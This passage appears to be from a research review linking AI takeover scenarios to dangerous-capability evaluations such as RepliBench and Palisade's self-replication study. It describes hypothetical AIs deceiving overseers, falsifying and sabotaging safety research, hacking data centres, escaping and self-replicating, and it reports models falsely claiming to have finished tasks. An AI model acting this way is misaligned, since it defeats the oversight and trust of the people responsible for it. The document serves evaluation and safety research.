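|---|---|---|
| 1 | U3 improves itself until it does research 100 times faster than human experts | AI research |
| 2 | It recognises tests of its loyalty and passes them | Situational awareness, deception |
| 3 | It installs malware throughout OpenEye's data centres and falsifies safety research | Hacking, deception |
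| 4 | It slips a copy to a foreign spy, reaches the internet from a hastily set-up server and earns enough to run the equivalent of 10,000 advanced AI chips | Self-replication, making money |
| 5 | Through front companies, it directs laboratory workers who unknowingly build biological weapons | Biology, deception, management |
| 6 | It starts a war, releases the weapons and rebuilds industry with human recruits and robots | Strategy, manipulation, military command |

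U3 needs some of these abilities more than others. After step 3, it controls its developer's data centres and does most of its thinking there, so it does not need the outside copies for computing power. It uses them to trade and to talk to people. It needs money for the laboratories. It does not need the ability to work without human labour, because technicians do the laboratory work and recruits set up the first production lines after the collapse. Robots do not outnumber human workers until 2031.

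U3 resorts to weapons because rival AI systems are catching up and it cannot wait for people to put it in charge. The AI systems in *AI 2027* can wait, and people give them nearly everything U3 has to steal or build. The two pathways require different capabilities largely because the AI systems in them have different amounts of time. An AI system that expects competitors or a shutdown soon has to be good at hacking, secret weapons research and war, while one that expects people to trust it more each year mainly needs that trust to keep growing.

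Clymer's scenario set the war and the pandemic in mid-2026, and neither happened. He had written that he did not expect AI progress to be that fast, so this is stronger evidence against the scenario's dates than against its steps.

### Working back from the outcome

RAND, an American think tank, approached the problem from the other end in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its researchers examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate, as The Sociable reported. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explained in Scientific American that an AI system would need four things:

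1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
4. the ability to carry on without people, because some would survive the initial collapse and it would have to pursue them

The team concluded that an AI system lacking any one of the four would fail. The first is a propensity, not a capability, and the second may be an affordance if a government connects an AI system to its weapons. A capability evaluation could test the third and fourth, and also the second where the system would have to break in.

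Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the order of events matters. Once AI systems have lasting control, they can order some people to kill others, as human regimes have done with simple technology, and they can take as long as they like. On this view, gaining control is the hard part, and causing extinction afterwards requires little more. The objection is a good one for anyone concerned with takeover. RAND's list describes what extinction requires better than what takeover requires, since an AI system that ruled a working human population would not need the fourth ability.

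Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, avoided listing capabilities in their *Loss of Control Playbook* because they judged that researchers do not yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They also declined to discuss which combinations or levels would be sufficient. They concentrated on people's decisions about where an AI system works, what affordances it has and which of those it may use. For example, they say that before connecting a system to a tool, a company should ask whether the task requires it, consider every action it would make possible and restrict permissions to the minimum.

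They still expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. This approach doesn't give capability testers a list of capabilities to test for.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, name five conditions that matter when an AI system acts on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. The last means anticipating how others will respond and adapting to them. They summarise the danger as a function:

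ρ = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)

The first five letters stand for those conditions, M for misalignment and W for the weakness of safeguards. The paper does not specify f, so nobody can calculate ρ, and it says that a catastrophe does not need all five conditions. For example, a single brief action might do lasting harm without persistence. Capability and strategic competence are the AI system's own abilities, but autonomy and access are mostly granted by people, and persistence can come from ordinary scheduling software or from an organisation that cannot work without the system. The formula therefore lists what to investigate, but an evaluator cannot use it to determine which failed test would rule out a catastrophe.

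### Sabotage and gradual disempowerment

In some pathways, no testable model seizes power. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, described one in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024). He thinks a superintelligent model would probably be the one to take over, but that the decisive failure would come earlier, around when AI systems of roughly human ability start to do most alignment research.

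In his first example, a company uses a misaligned model to run experiments that test for misalignment, including its own. The model mislabels the parts of its network involved in deception and designs traps that it will later recognise. It adds bugs that make safety experiments look more successful than they were. It also adds harmless code that looks suspicious, so that reviewers get used to false alarms. All this helps its goals survive in its successors. In his second example, copies of a model working in the US government trick employees into revealing secrets, which the copies then pass to China.

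Hubinger finds that a model needs the same four capabilities in both examples: making a good plan, following it consistently across many copies, understanding its own situation, and acting without arousing suspicion. The model needs only modest persuasion skills, because employees who use it every day may give it secrets by accident. It needs no weapons and no computers of its own.

He also sketched a test that would rule out this pathway if the model failed. Evaluators simulate an AI company that is about to review a misaligned model. The review would normally catch the misalignment, but the model runs the experiments and advises the people who will decide. To pass, it must get itself or similar models deployed, copy itself outside the company, or leak secrets that would let others replicate it. One copy devises the strategy and writes instructions, which the other copies must follow without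 further contact unless they find a covert way to communicate. Evaluators put the copies in realistic mock-ups of their jobs, and an umpire judges the outcome.

Hubinger would set the test's difficulty by having teams of people play the model's part. Most unprepared teams should fail, and at least some well-prepared ones should succeed. He did not think anyone could build the whole test in the short term, and he assumed perfect elicitation. A model that failed the test might still win the public over to AI simply by being persuasive in ordinary conversations. Even so, the proposal is a rare example of a test derived from a takeover pathway with a stated level of skill.

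*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence if AI only came to do most human work better or more cheaply. The process needs no plan, and no AI system has to deceive anyone or seek power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to protect themselves in another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies can neglect its citizens' skills and health without losing much revenue.

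This may not be a takeover in the strict sense, since humans can lose control without AI systems deliberately gaining it. Stix and colleagues left it out of their classification because of its uncertain nature. Sienicki and Sienicki include it, but they stress that delegation alone is not enough. People must also permanently lose every realistic way of taking decisions back. They account for it with an identity:

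P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment after an AI-related catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent and Q is 90 percent. The first term, the chance of a catastrophe that leads to one of those outcomes, is then 0.2 percent. Adding a 1 percent chance of gradual disempowerment brings the total risk to 1.2 percent. In this invented example, tests that prevented every catastrophe would leave five-sixths of the risk.

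### Objections to scenarios

A detailed scenario can feel more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it more vivid but also less probable. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the last, has only about an 11 percent chance of happening. Lifland accepts that this applies to the details of *AI 2027*. He recalls that the team put the chance of AI systems developing the particular goals in the scenario at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He told AXRP that they tried to get the main events right, then filled in specifics they knew were unlikely, because a concrete story gives critics something to disagree with. They added a happier second ending partly so that readers would not think they were overconfident.

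He also sees a problem with always picking the most likely event. If each month has a 3 percent chance of something extraordinary, the best guess for any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about 67 percent. A story made up entirely of likely months would be unrealistically calm, and Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still has too few strange events.

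His reply is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but it is less helpful for listing required capabilities, since the list can change with the details. The case for testing a capability is weak if only one scenario requires it and much stronger if scenarios with quite different details all do.

Another complaint is that the humans in these stories do too little. Clymer expected readers to object that the experiments would take too long or that governments would intervene, and he asked them to remember that a vast population of superhuman AI systems would be more capable than a blogger writing on a Sunday afternoon. This reply has some merit, since a beginner can predict that a chess grandmaster will win without predicting the moves. But anyone could defend any story against any objection this way, and the reply gives an evaluator nothing to measure.

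Karnofsky answered two versions of the complaint. The first is that competing AI systems would keep one another in check. He replied that this does not help if the systems side with each other against humans, so his argument depends on his assumption that they could and would coordinate. The second is that there would be warning signs. He agreed that there probably would be, but pointed out that civil wars also have warning signs and can still break out quickly once rebels see a chance of winning.

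Government responses affect how the stories end in both *AI 2027* and its variant. In the variant, constant trouble from rogue AI systems leads the United States and China to cooperate earlier, and no AI system takes over. Lifland and his coauthors tried for some time to write an ending in which the world slowed down for long enough to be confident of safety, but could not make the international politics realistic. Each of these outcomes rests on the writers' political judgement. The skill an AI system needs to take over depends on the resistance it meets, so a list of required capabilities includes a political forecast, even if only an unstated one.

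Scenarios also tend to include steps without specifying how skilled an AI system must be to perform them. Partway through his story, Clymer admits that he has not studied biology seriously since high school and was tempted to rely on a "superintelligence of the gaps", an intelligence so great that the story need not explain how it wins. He writes out the remaining steps anyway, but warns that his guesses are probably wildly wrong.

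Other writers are more specific. *AI 2027* describes Agent-2 as slightly worse than the best human hackers, though thousands of copies can work in parallel. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* gives the same model numerical scores, including 1.9 for hacking, which it equates with top human professionals, and 1.6 for bioweapons. For programming, Kokotajlo and colleagues used METR's time horizon. They wrote that if the trend kept accelerating, AI systems might by March 2027 complete tasks that take a skilled human years, with 80 percent reliability. They treated this as enough for superhuman programming but were highly uncertain about what horizon that would require. These figures describe the AI systems in the stories but don't show that a takeover would fail if the system were slightly less skilled, which an evaluator would need to know to set a threshold.

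### Which capabilities the pathways share

The most common requirement is planning over many steps with some understanding of one's own situation, which seven of the nine pathways in the table below depend on. Deception is the second most common, with six pathways requiring it and two more including it as an option. A model that could neither plan nor deceive would fail on nearly every pathway, but gradual disempowerment would be unaffected.

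Hacking and persuasion appear in most of the pathways but are strictly required in few, because one can often replace the other. A model that cannot hack past an identity check may be able to persuade someone to help it. Failing a test of one skill is therefore much more informative if the model has also failed a test of the other.

Self-replication was a main concern of the first autonomy evaluations in 2023, yet only the rogue-replication pathway strictly requires it. In four other pathways, people run the copies of the AI system. The pathways differ most in how much they require AI research, weapons and independence from human labour. AI research is essential where power comes from rapid self-improvement, and weapons are essential where AI systems have to defeat people who can still resist. Independence from human labour matters most if the AI systems intend to kill everyone, or if, as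 in gradual disempowerment, institutions no longer depend on people.

In the table, R means the pathway requires the capability, and O means the capability is one of several ways to complete a step. H means humans supply it, and a dash means the pathway does not depend on it or the author does not mention it. The rogue-replication row covers only the first wave of escaped systems, before Agent-4. Assigning the letters takes some judgement, especially when an AI in a story uses one capability and it is unclear whether another would have worked.

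| Pathway | Planning | Deception | AI research | Hacking | Persuasion | Self-replication | Money and computers | Coordination among AI systems | Weapons or military control | Independence from human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (2014) | R | R | R | O | O | O | O | – | O | O |
| Sheer numbers (2022) | R | R | O | O | O | H | O | R | R | O |
| Power-seeking premises (2022) | R | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O |
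| AI 2027, race ending (2025) | R | R | R | – | O | H | H | R | O | R |
| Rogue replication, first wave | R | O | – | O | O | R | R | – | – | – |
| Two-year takeover (2025) | R | R | R | R | R | O | R | R | R | H |
| RAND's extinction requirements (2025) | – | R | – | O | R | – | – | – | R | R |
| Sabotage of safety research (2024) | R | R | R | – | O | H | H | R | – | – |
| Gradual disempowerment (2025) | – | – | – | – | – | H | H | – | – | R |

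## Where the lists of tested capabilities come from

Most takeover pathways require deception and planning over many steps, but OpenAI does not commit to measuring either ability before each major release. It considered both but gave them lower priority under the rules for sorting capabilities in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability closely, with tests at each major release and a threshold for safeguards, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

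- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in this area would lead to harm on that scale.
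- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI has three of these "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It maintains a threat model for each, which an internal group of safety leaders reviews and approves, so a capability formally needs a pathway to harm to be listed. But the framework describes each pathway in only a few sentences and cites no published account of a takeover. For self-improvement, OpenAI reasons that much faster AI research could create new capabilities and risks too quickly for its oversight practices to catch them, and that humans might then struggle to keep control of the system. Bostrom's pathway and *AI 2027* both begin similarly,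 but OpenAI's description ends when oversight fails and doesn't cover how an AI system might then gain power.

Five more capabilities are "Research Categories", for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests and has set no thresholds. They are long-range autonomy (acting alone over long periods), sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards (which includes deception), and nuclear and radiological weapons. All but the last describe things an AI system might do during a takeover. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked autonomy as a single category. It then split the category up, kept tracking self-improvement, and made long-range autonomy and self-replication Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough.

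OpenAI also categorizes capabilities partly by how easily it can measure them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas where OpenAI has "mature evaluations", and says that some of the others need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Nuclear weapons are among those that need more research, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer thezvi objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

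This objection has some force. Measurability is a sensible criterion for choosing tests, since a threshold for something nobody can measure would never trigger action. But a capability that is hard to measure can be just as dangerous as one that is easy to measure, and may need safeguards just as much. OpenAI partly allows for this. If a model reaches a threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI may require evidence that its safeguards would work against a misaligned model, including one with a known ability to undermine them. A model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but below the thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger that requirement.

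The criteria also mostly apply to one capability at a time. OpenAI puts some capabilities in the research group because they cause no direct harm themselves, though they could weaken safeguards against other risks. Many of the abilities in takeover pathways are like this. Deception harms few people on its own, but a model that is good at both deception and AI research could sabotage the training of its successors. OpenAI does discuss one combination, hacking and acting alone for long periods. A model that could do both might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would leave OpenAI unable to track or reduce any other risk. But it defines self-replication to exclude cases that also use a tracked capability. The escaped systems in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* would fit this definition poorly because many of them hack.

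### The EU Code's lists

The EU's Code of Practice gives companies less choice about which risks to consider. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, a step that ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as compiling a list from the types of risk in the Code's appendix. Every signatory must therefore assess loss of control, even if it has no mature way to measure it.

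The Code also lists capabilities and propensities that companies should consider as possible sources of these risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, give them as follows:

| Capabilities | Propensities |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Misalignment with human intent or values |
| CBRN capabilities | Using capabilities in harmful ways |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Hallucination |
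| Autonomy | Discriminatory bias |
| Learning new tasks | Unreliable performance |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategy | Lawlessness |
| Self-reasoning | Pursuing goals, harmful resistance and power-seeking |
| Evading human oversight | Colluding with other AI systems |
| Self-replication, self-improvement and self-modification | Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems |
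| Automated AI research and development | |
| Processing text, images, audio and other data | |
| Using tools, including computers | |
| Controlling physical systems | |

These lists include most of what takeover pathways require. Self-replication and evading oversight both appear, only three months after OpenAI assigned similar capabilities to its research group. Other entries, such as discriminatory bias, matter for other harms but have no obvious role in a takeover. The lists don't mention earning money or acquiring computing power. They include coordination among AI systems as a tendency to collude, but a model with that tendency may not be able to collude without getting caught. The entry closest to independence from human labour is the control of physical systems, which is only part of what an economy without human workers would need.

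Prandi and colleagues point out that the Code has no formal mapping from its four main risks to these capabilities and propensities. A company must assess loss of control and consider long-horizon planning, but it has to work out for itself how such planning might lead to loss of control. The Code expects companies to do this work and, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, to use what they learn from modelling a risk when they design their evaluations. The Code thus requires companies to do something close to deriving their evaluations from a threat model, but they must supply that model themselves.

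The Code and a similar law in California have already lengthened OpenAI's list. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with both. The new framework covers the Code's four risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* a year earlier. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

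The process in the new framework looks much like deriving tests from threat models. OpenAI identifies a risk, develops scenarios and threat models for it, tests for those specific threats, and compares the results with a series of risk tiers. But it does not set out the scenarios, so outsiders cannot check whether the tests follow from them. It also calls its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement. The company is still in the early stages of developing a method to assess harmful manipulation, and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Regulation put both loss of control and harmful manipulation on OpenAI's list before the company had settled on how to measure them.

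### What general benchmarks cover

Prandi and colleagues also checked how well common benchmarks cover the Code's lists. They chose five benchmarks after looking at which ones OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report for their models, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. Almost 60 percent came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and another 30 percent from BBQ, a test of social bias.

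The team used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. To check the labels, they compared Gemini's with those that human experts had already given a sample of 597 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, higher than the two other models they tried.

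Gemini found 104,640 questions that tested for hallucination. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, or colluding with other AI systems.

Because the Code has no mapping from risks to capabilities, the researchers made their own. For loss of control, they counted 844 questions, or 0.4 percent of the total. This overstates the coverage, because 813 of them were about misalignment, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, which a model can have and still behave badly. Of the other 31 questions, 15 were about power-seeking, 11 about self-reasoning and five about autonomy. The self-reasoning questions tested whether a model knows what it doesn't know, not whether it recognises that it is being tested.

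The 0.4 percent figure depends on which topics the researchers counted under each risk. They left long-horizon planning out of loss of control, although most takeover pathways require it, and adding its 851 questions would roughly double the figure. They reported 88 percent coverage of harmful manipulation, but they counted hallucination and bias as parts of that risk, and only 642 questions were about manipulation, persuasion or deception. The zeros are more robust because they do not depend on these choices.

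But even the zeros are weak evidence about developers' own dangerous-capability tests. The six benchmarks consist mostly of questions to answer, and none gives an agent a long task with tools. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model can replicate itself. Two years earlier, METR's 12-task suite had used agents to test parts of self-replication. The study also left out SecureBio, a biology test it had found in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports, so its count of only 17 questions on CBRN capabilities doesn't measure how much those companies test for them.

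Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers commission specialised tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They argue that the gap in evidence of compliance remains because these tests are often confidential and not part of any standard system of public accountability. This is a reasonable complaint about transparency, but the study cannot show that nobody tests for the abilities a takeover would require.

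### Tests of agents that exceed their limits

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) is a more recent audit that covers tests of agents. Mohamed Aly Bouke of Multimedia University in Malaysia looked for evaluations from January 2025 to late September 2026 in which an agent acts over more than one step, so tests in which a model only answers or refuses a single prompt did not count. Each evaluation also had to measure at least one of five things: unauthorised actions, stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible, shortcuts that violate the task's specification, running out of budget (the number of attempts or amount of time allowed), or persistence. Bouke found 102 evaluations that qualified.

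| What the evaluation does | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Records an unauthorised effect or a violated specification | 87 |
| Treats safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Does both of the above | 20 |
| Distinguishes blocked attempts from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Does not separate running out of budget from failing | 79 |
| Does not state whether the agent knows its budget | 90 |
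| Involves several agents, at least partly | 16 |
| Releases step-by-step records, at least partly | 26 |

The distinction between blocked and successful attempts matters because a result can depend as much on the test environment as on the agent. Bouke expresses the chance that an agent exceeds its limits on a given attempt as

e = a × b

where a is the chance that it tries something unauthorised and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and completed them in 41 percent, so b was about one half. Evaluators who recorded only completed actions would have missed half of the runs in which the model tried. They might also have wrongly expected it to behave as well somewhere with weaker barriers.

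The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1 percent chance of completing its task properly and a 1 percent chance of exceeding its limits, and otherwise tries again. If these chances stay constant, the probability that it exceeds its limits within K attempts is

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where h is the total chance that the run ends on a given attempt, here 2 percent. The result is about 9 percent for 10 attempts and 43 percent for 100. An agent that looks fairly safe in a short test could therefore be much less safe when it works for longer. Bouke judged that 53 of the 102 evaluations did not report their budgets in a form that would allow this kind of calculation.

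The audit shows that researchers have built many tests of whether agents respect limits, but Bouke did not examine how many of those tests follow from a takeover pathway. The selection criteria also favour behaviour over ability, so a test of how well a model does AI research would qualify only if it also measured something like shortcuts or unauthorised actions. Four of the nine takeover pathways require AI systems to coordinate, but few of the tests involve more than one agent.

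Some of the counts are uncertain. A second reader checked a sample of 30 evaluations. The two readers agreed in 90 percent of cases on whether a test recorded an unauthorised outcome or violated specification, but in only 73 to 77 percent on finer points, such as whether it distinguished blocked attempts. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original sources. Even if every unclear answer counted in the evaluations' favour, only 27 would treat both safe stopping and unauthorised outcomes as results in their own right, so the main finding holds.

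### Mapping scores to takeover scenarios afterwards

The website *TakeOverBench* connects tests to takeover more directly, but it does so after the fact. Its makers, the campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, did not design any new tests. They collected scores from existing benchmarks, sorted them under the dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023, and assigned those capabilities to four scenarios:

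| Takeover scenario | Capabilities assigned to it |
|---|---|
| AI uses weapons of mass destruction | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation and three more |
| AI uses persuasion and manipulation | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence, self-proliferation and two more |
| AI improves itself | AI development |
| AI systems in powerful positions collude | Long-horizon planning, situational awareness, political strategy |

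The scenarios draw their capabilities from an existing list, so they have the same gaps. The collusion scenario omits the ability to coordinate with other AI systems, the skill it most obviously needs, because Shevlane and colleagues had no separate entry for it. The self-improvement scenario includes only AI development, while Bostrom's version and *AI 2027* also require planning and deception. A reader who saw a high score for AI development might conclude that this kind of takeover was close, even if the model planned poorly and could not hide its aims.

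In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory acknowledge that nobody knows how the latest models score on many leading benchmarks. For example, when the site launched, nobody had run RepliBench, a set of self-replication tests, for almost a year. The two groups also think that existential threat models have received too little serious academic attention. Even with accurate threat models, they say, researchers would not know exactly where the "red lines" are, meaning the capability levels at which a scenario becomes possible. Even if researchers knew these levels, they could not always measure them reliably with benchmarks. The site can therefore show that models are getting better at tests related to a scenario, but not how close that scenario is.

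*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly criticizes the lack of threat models that explain, step by step, how AI systems could go from their current capabilities to causing a catastrophe. Several such models exist, but few specify the level of skill each step requires.

The Existential Risk Observatory has begun a study of these threat models, *Solving the Right Problem*, with the research group MIT FutureTech and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The study starts with a systematic review of published accounts of how AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The team is looking for documents that develop causal mechanisms and pathways, and excludes those that only cite or assume them. In May 2026 the team was still asking experts to suggest documents, and it does not appear to have published any results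 by early December.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment* lists the planned next steps: seeking agreement on the main disputed assumptions, and studying what different threat models imply for alignment, governance and the balance between attack and defence. These steps do not include designing capability tests.

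## Self-replication, persistence and resource acquisition

Tests for self-replication come closer to being derived from a takeover pathway than tests for any other capability in those pathways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started from a scenario in which an AI system spreads across the internet, worked out what the system would have to do, and built tests for each part. But only the rogue-replication pathway strictly requires self-replication, and a system on that pathway also needs resources and persistence.

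Self-replication means that a model gets a working copy of itself running on other computers. Persistence means that it keeps running despite failures or attempts to shut it down. Resource acquisition means that it obtains money, computing power or access that nobody has given it. A model can have any of these abilities without the others.

Suppose a model copies itself to a server that somebody has rented until the end of the month. The model has replicated once the copy runs. But if the copy cannot pay the next bill, the hosting company will shut it down, whether or not the company knows it is an AI.

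Suppose an agent runs an online shop through its user's bank account and makes $5,000. The agent has some commercial skill, but the account is an affordance provided by the user. Its success doesn't show whether it could have opened an account itself, and the user can cut off its access to the money at any time.

An ordinary program can bring an AI system back after a crash or power cut by checking every minute whether it is running and restarting it if not. Recovering from such accidents is mostly a matter of good engineering. But an administrator who wants the system gone can delete both programs. To survive a determined shutdown, the system would have to outlast people who learn and adapt, and evaluators have barely tested this ability.

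### The first tests

In their 12-task study of 2023, Kinniment and colleagues used "autonomous replication and adaptation" to mean an agent's combined ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar problems. Their harder tasks included a targeted phishing attack and setting up an open-source language model on a new server. The suite could not measure how close the agents came to completing the tasks they failed.

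Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests of March 2024 estimated how close an agent was to completing a task it had failed, which is far more informative than a score of zero. Mary Phuong and colleagues divided their tasks into milestones. When an agent got stuck, a human expert helped by choosing among several actions the model proposed, and the researchers estimated how many bits of information the expert had supplied. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so an agent that needs ten bits of help would succeed alone roughly once in a thousand attempts (2 to the power of −10).

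Both suites tested some of the abilities that an escaped model might use, but neither came with an argument that the tests covered everything such a model would need.

### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tried to supply that argument. It adapted fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering in which an engineer starts with an accident, such as a plane losing all its engines, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The researchers started with a model replicating across the internet without human help and identified four capabilities it would need. They kept dividing these until each branch ended in something they could test.

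This produced 20 task families, meaning groups of similar tasks of varying difficulty. AISI's summary lists 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another.

| Component | Example task | How models did in the 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining model weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
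| Replicating onto computers | Install working copies across a network, each able to do the same again | Weak |
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a cloud computing account; pass an identity check | Good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; failed the identity check completely |
| Persistence | Build a system for directing a network of machines, following a fixed specification | Weak |

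AISI tested seven models. The best one had a "pass@10" score above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when AISI counted only the hardest variants. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies this model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. On a single task, a model that succeeds in only about 6.7 percent of attempts would score 50 percent, because the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 0.5.

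Pass@10 is a reasonable score for tasks that a model can retry after failing, such as opening a cloud account. It probably overstates a model's ability to copy its weights out of a guarded network, because a failed attempt may set off an alarm and rule out a second one.

The identity check required a model to produce a selfie and a forged identity card with a matching photograph. Models often drew crude cards with a basic graphics program. The AI Security Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to accessing the traditional financial system without human help, but expected scores to rise substantially as image generation improved.

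Some failures may have had causes other than a lack of ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused after noticing that their environment was simulated. Other models submitted incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions not to.

AISI reported in December 2025 that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. The best models were still strongest at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

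Averaging a model's scores on the four components can hide one that blocks the whole process. Suppose a model scores 95, 90, 45 and 10 percent. The average is 60 percent, but if the model has one attempt at each component and the results are independent, it completes all four only about 4 percent of the time. The fault tree implies that the overall score should instead depend mostly on the weakest component, since a model needs all four. Where several methods would work for a component, such as earning money or stealing computing power, that component's score should depend mostly on the model's strongest method.

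AISI says a model that cannot perform all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, given the assumptions of its analysis. It adds that a model that passes every task could still fail at the whole process. The first claim is an inability argument, and it depends on the assumption that each component is required. If a model's weights are public, one of the four components is not required, because anybody can download the weights.

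### Joining the steps together

RepliBench tests the components of self-replication separately. Other researchers had already shown complete self-replication under easier conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the open model Qwen2.5-32B, given direct access to the destination machine, copied itself in 70 percent of attempts.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, removed that advantage. They put an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. After a single instruction, the agent had to break into the second machine without human help, copy a model and its scaffolding there, and get the copy to answer requests. The researchers recorded eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying, to see where each run failed.

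| Model | Release | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open weights) | – | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | – | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33 percent of runs. All these rates exclude refusals, which raises them substantially for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was about 15 percent.

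The milestones show that the Claude models' main difficulty came after the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but copied the weights across in only 22 percent of runs. Opus 4.5 usually copied them but then failed to get the copy working. This failure matches the weak component in RepliBench. Opus 4.6 largely overcame it within nine months of Opus 4's release.

The Qwen models copied themselves, but Air and colleagues had the Claude and GPT agents install a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT weights are on their developers' servers, and an agent that only exchanges messages with those servers cannot reach the weights. The 81 percent is therefore the rate at which Opus 4.6 could install another developer's model on a hacked machine. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic, which the study did not test.

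The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different weakness each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. In more controlled runs with the larger Qwen model, the first copy produced a second in 9 percent of runs, and the second produced a third in 6 percent.

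Air and colleagues made the targets easy to attack. Each had a single flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where the application could reveal them. The agent had the name of the machine to attack, and that machine had the expensive chips needed to run the copy. The researchers think the main bottleneck in the real world would probably be finding suitable machines that are also reachable and vulnerable, but they did not test this step.

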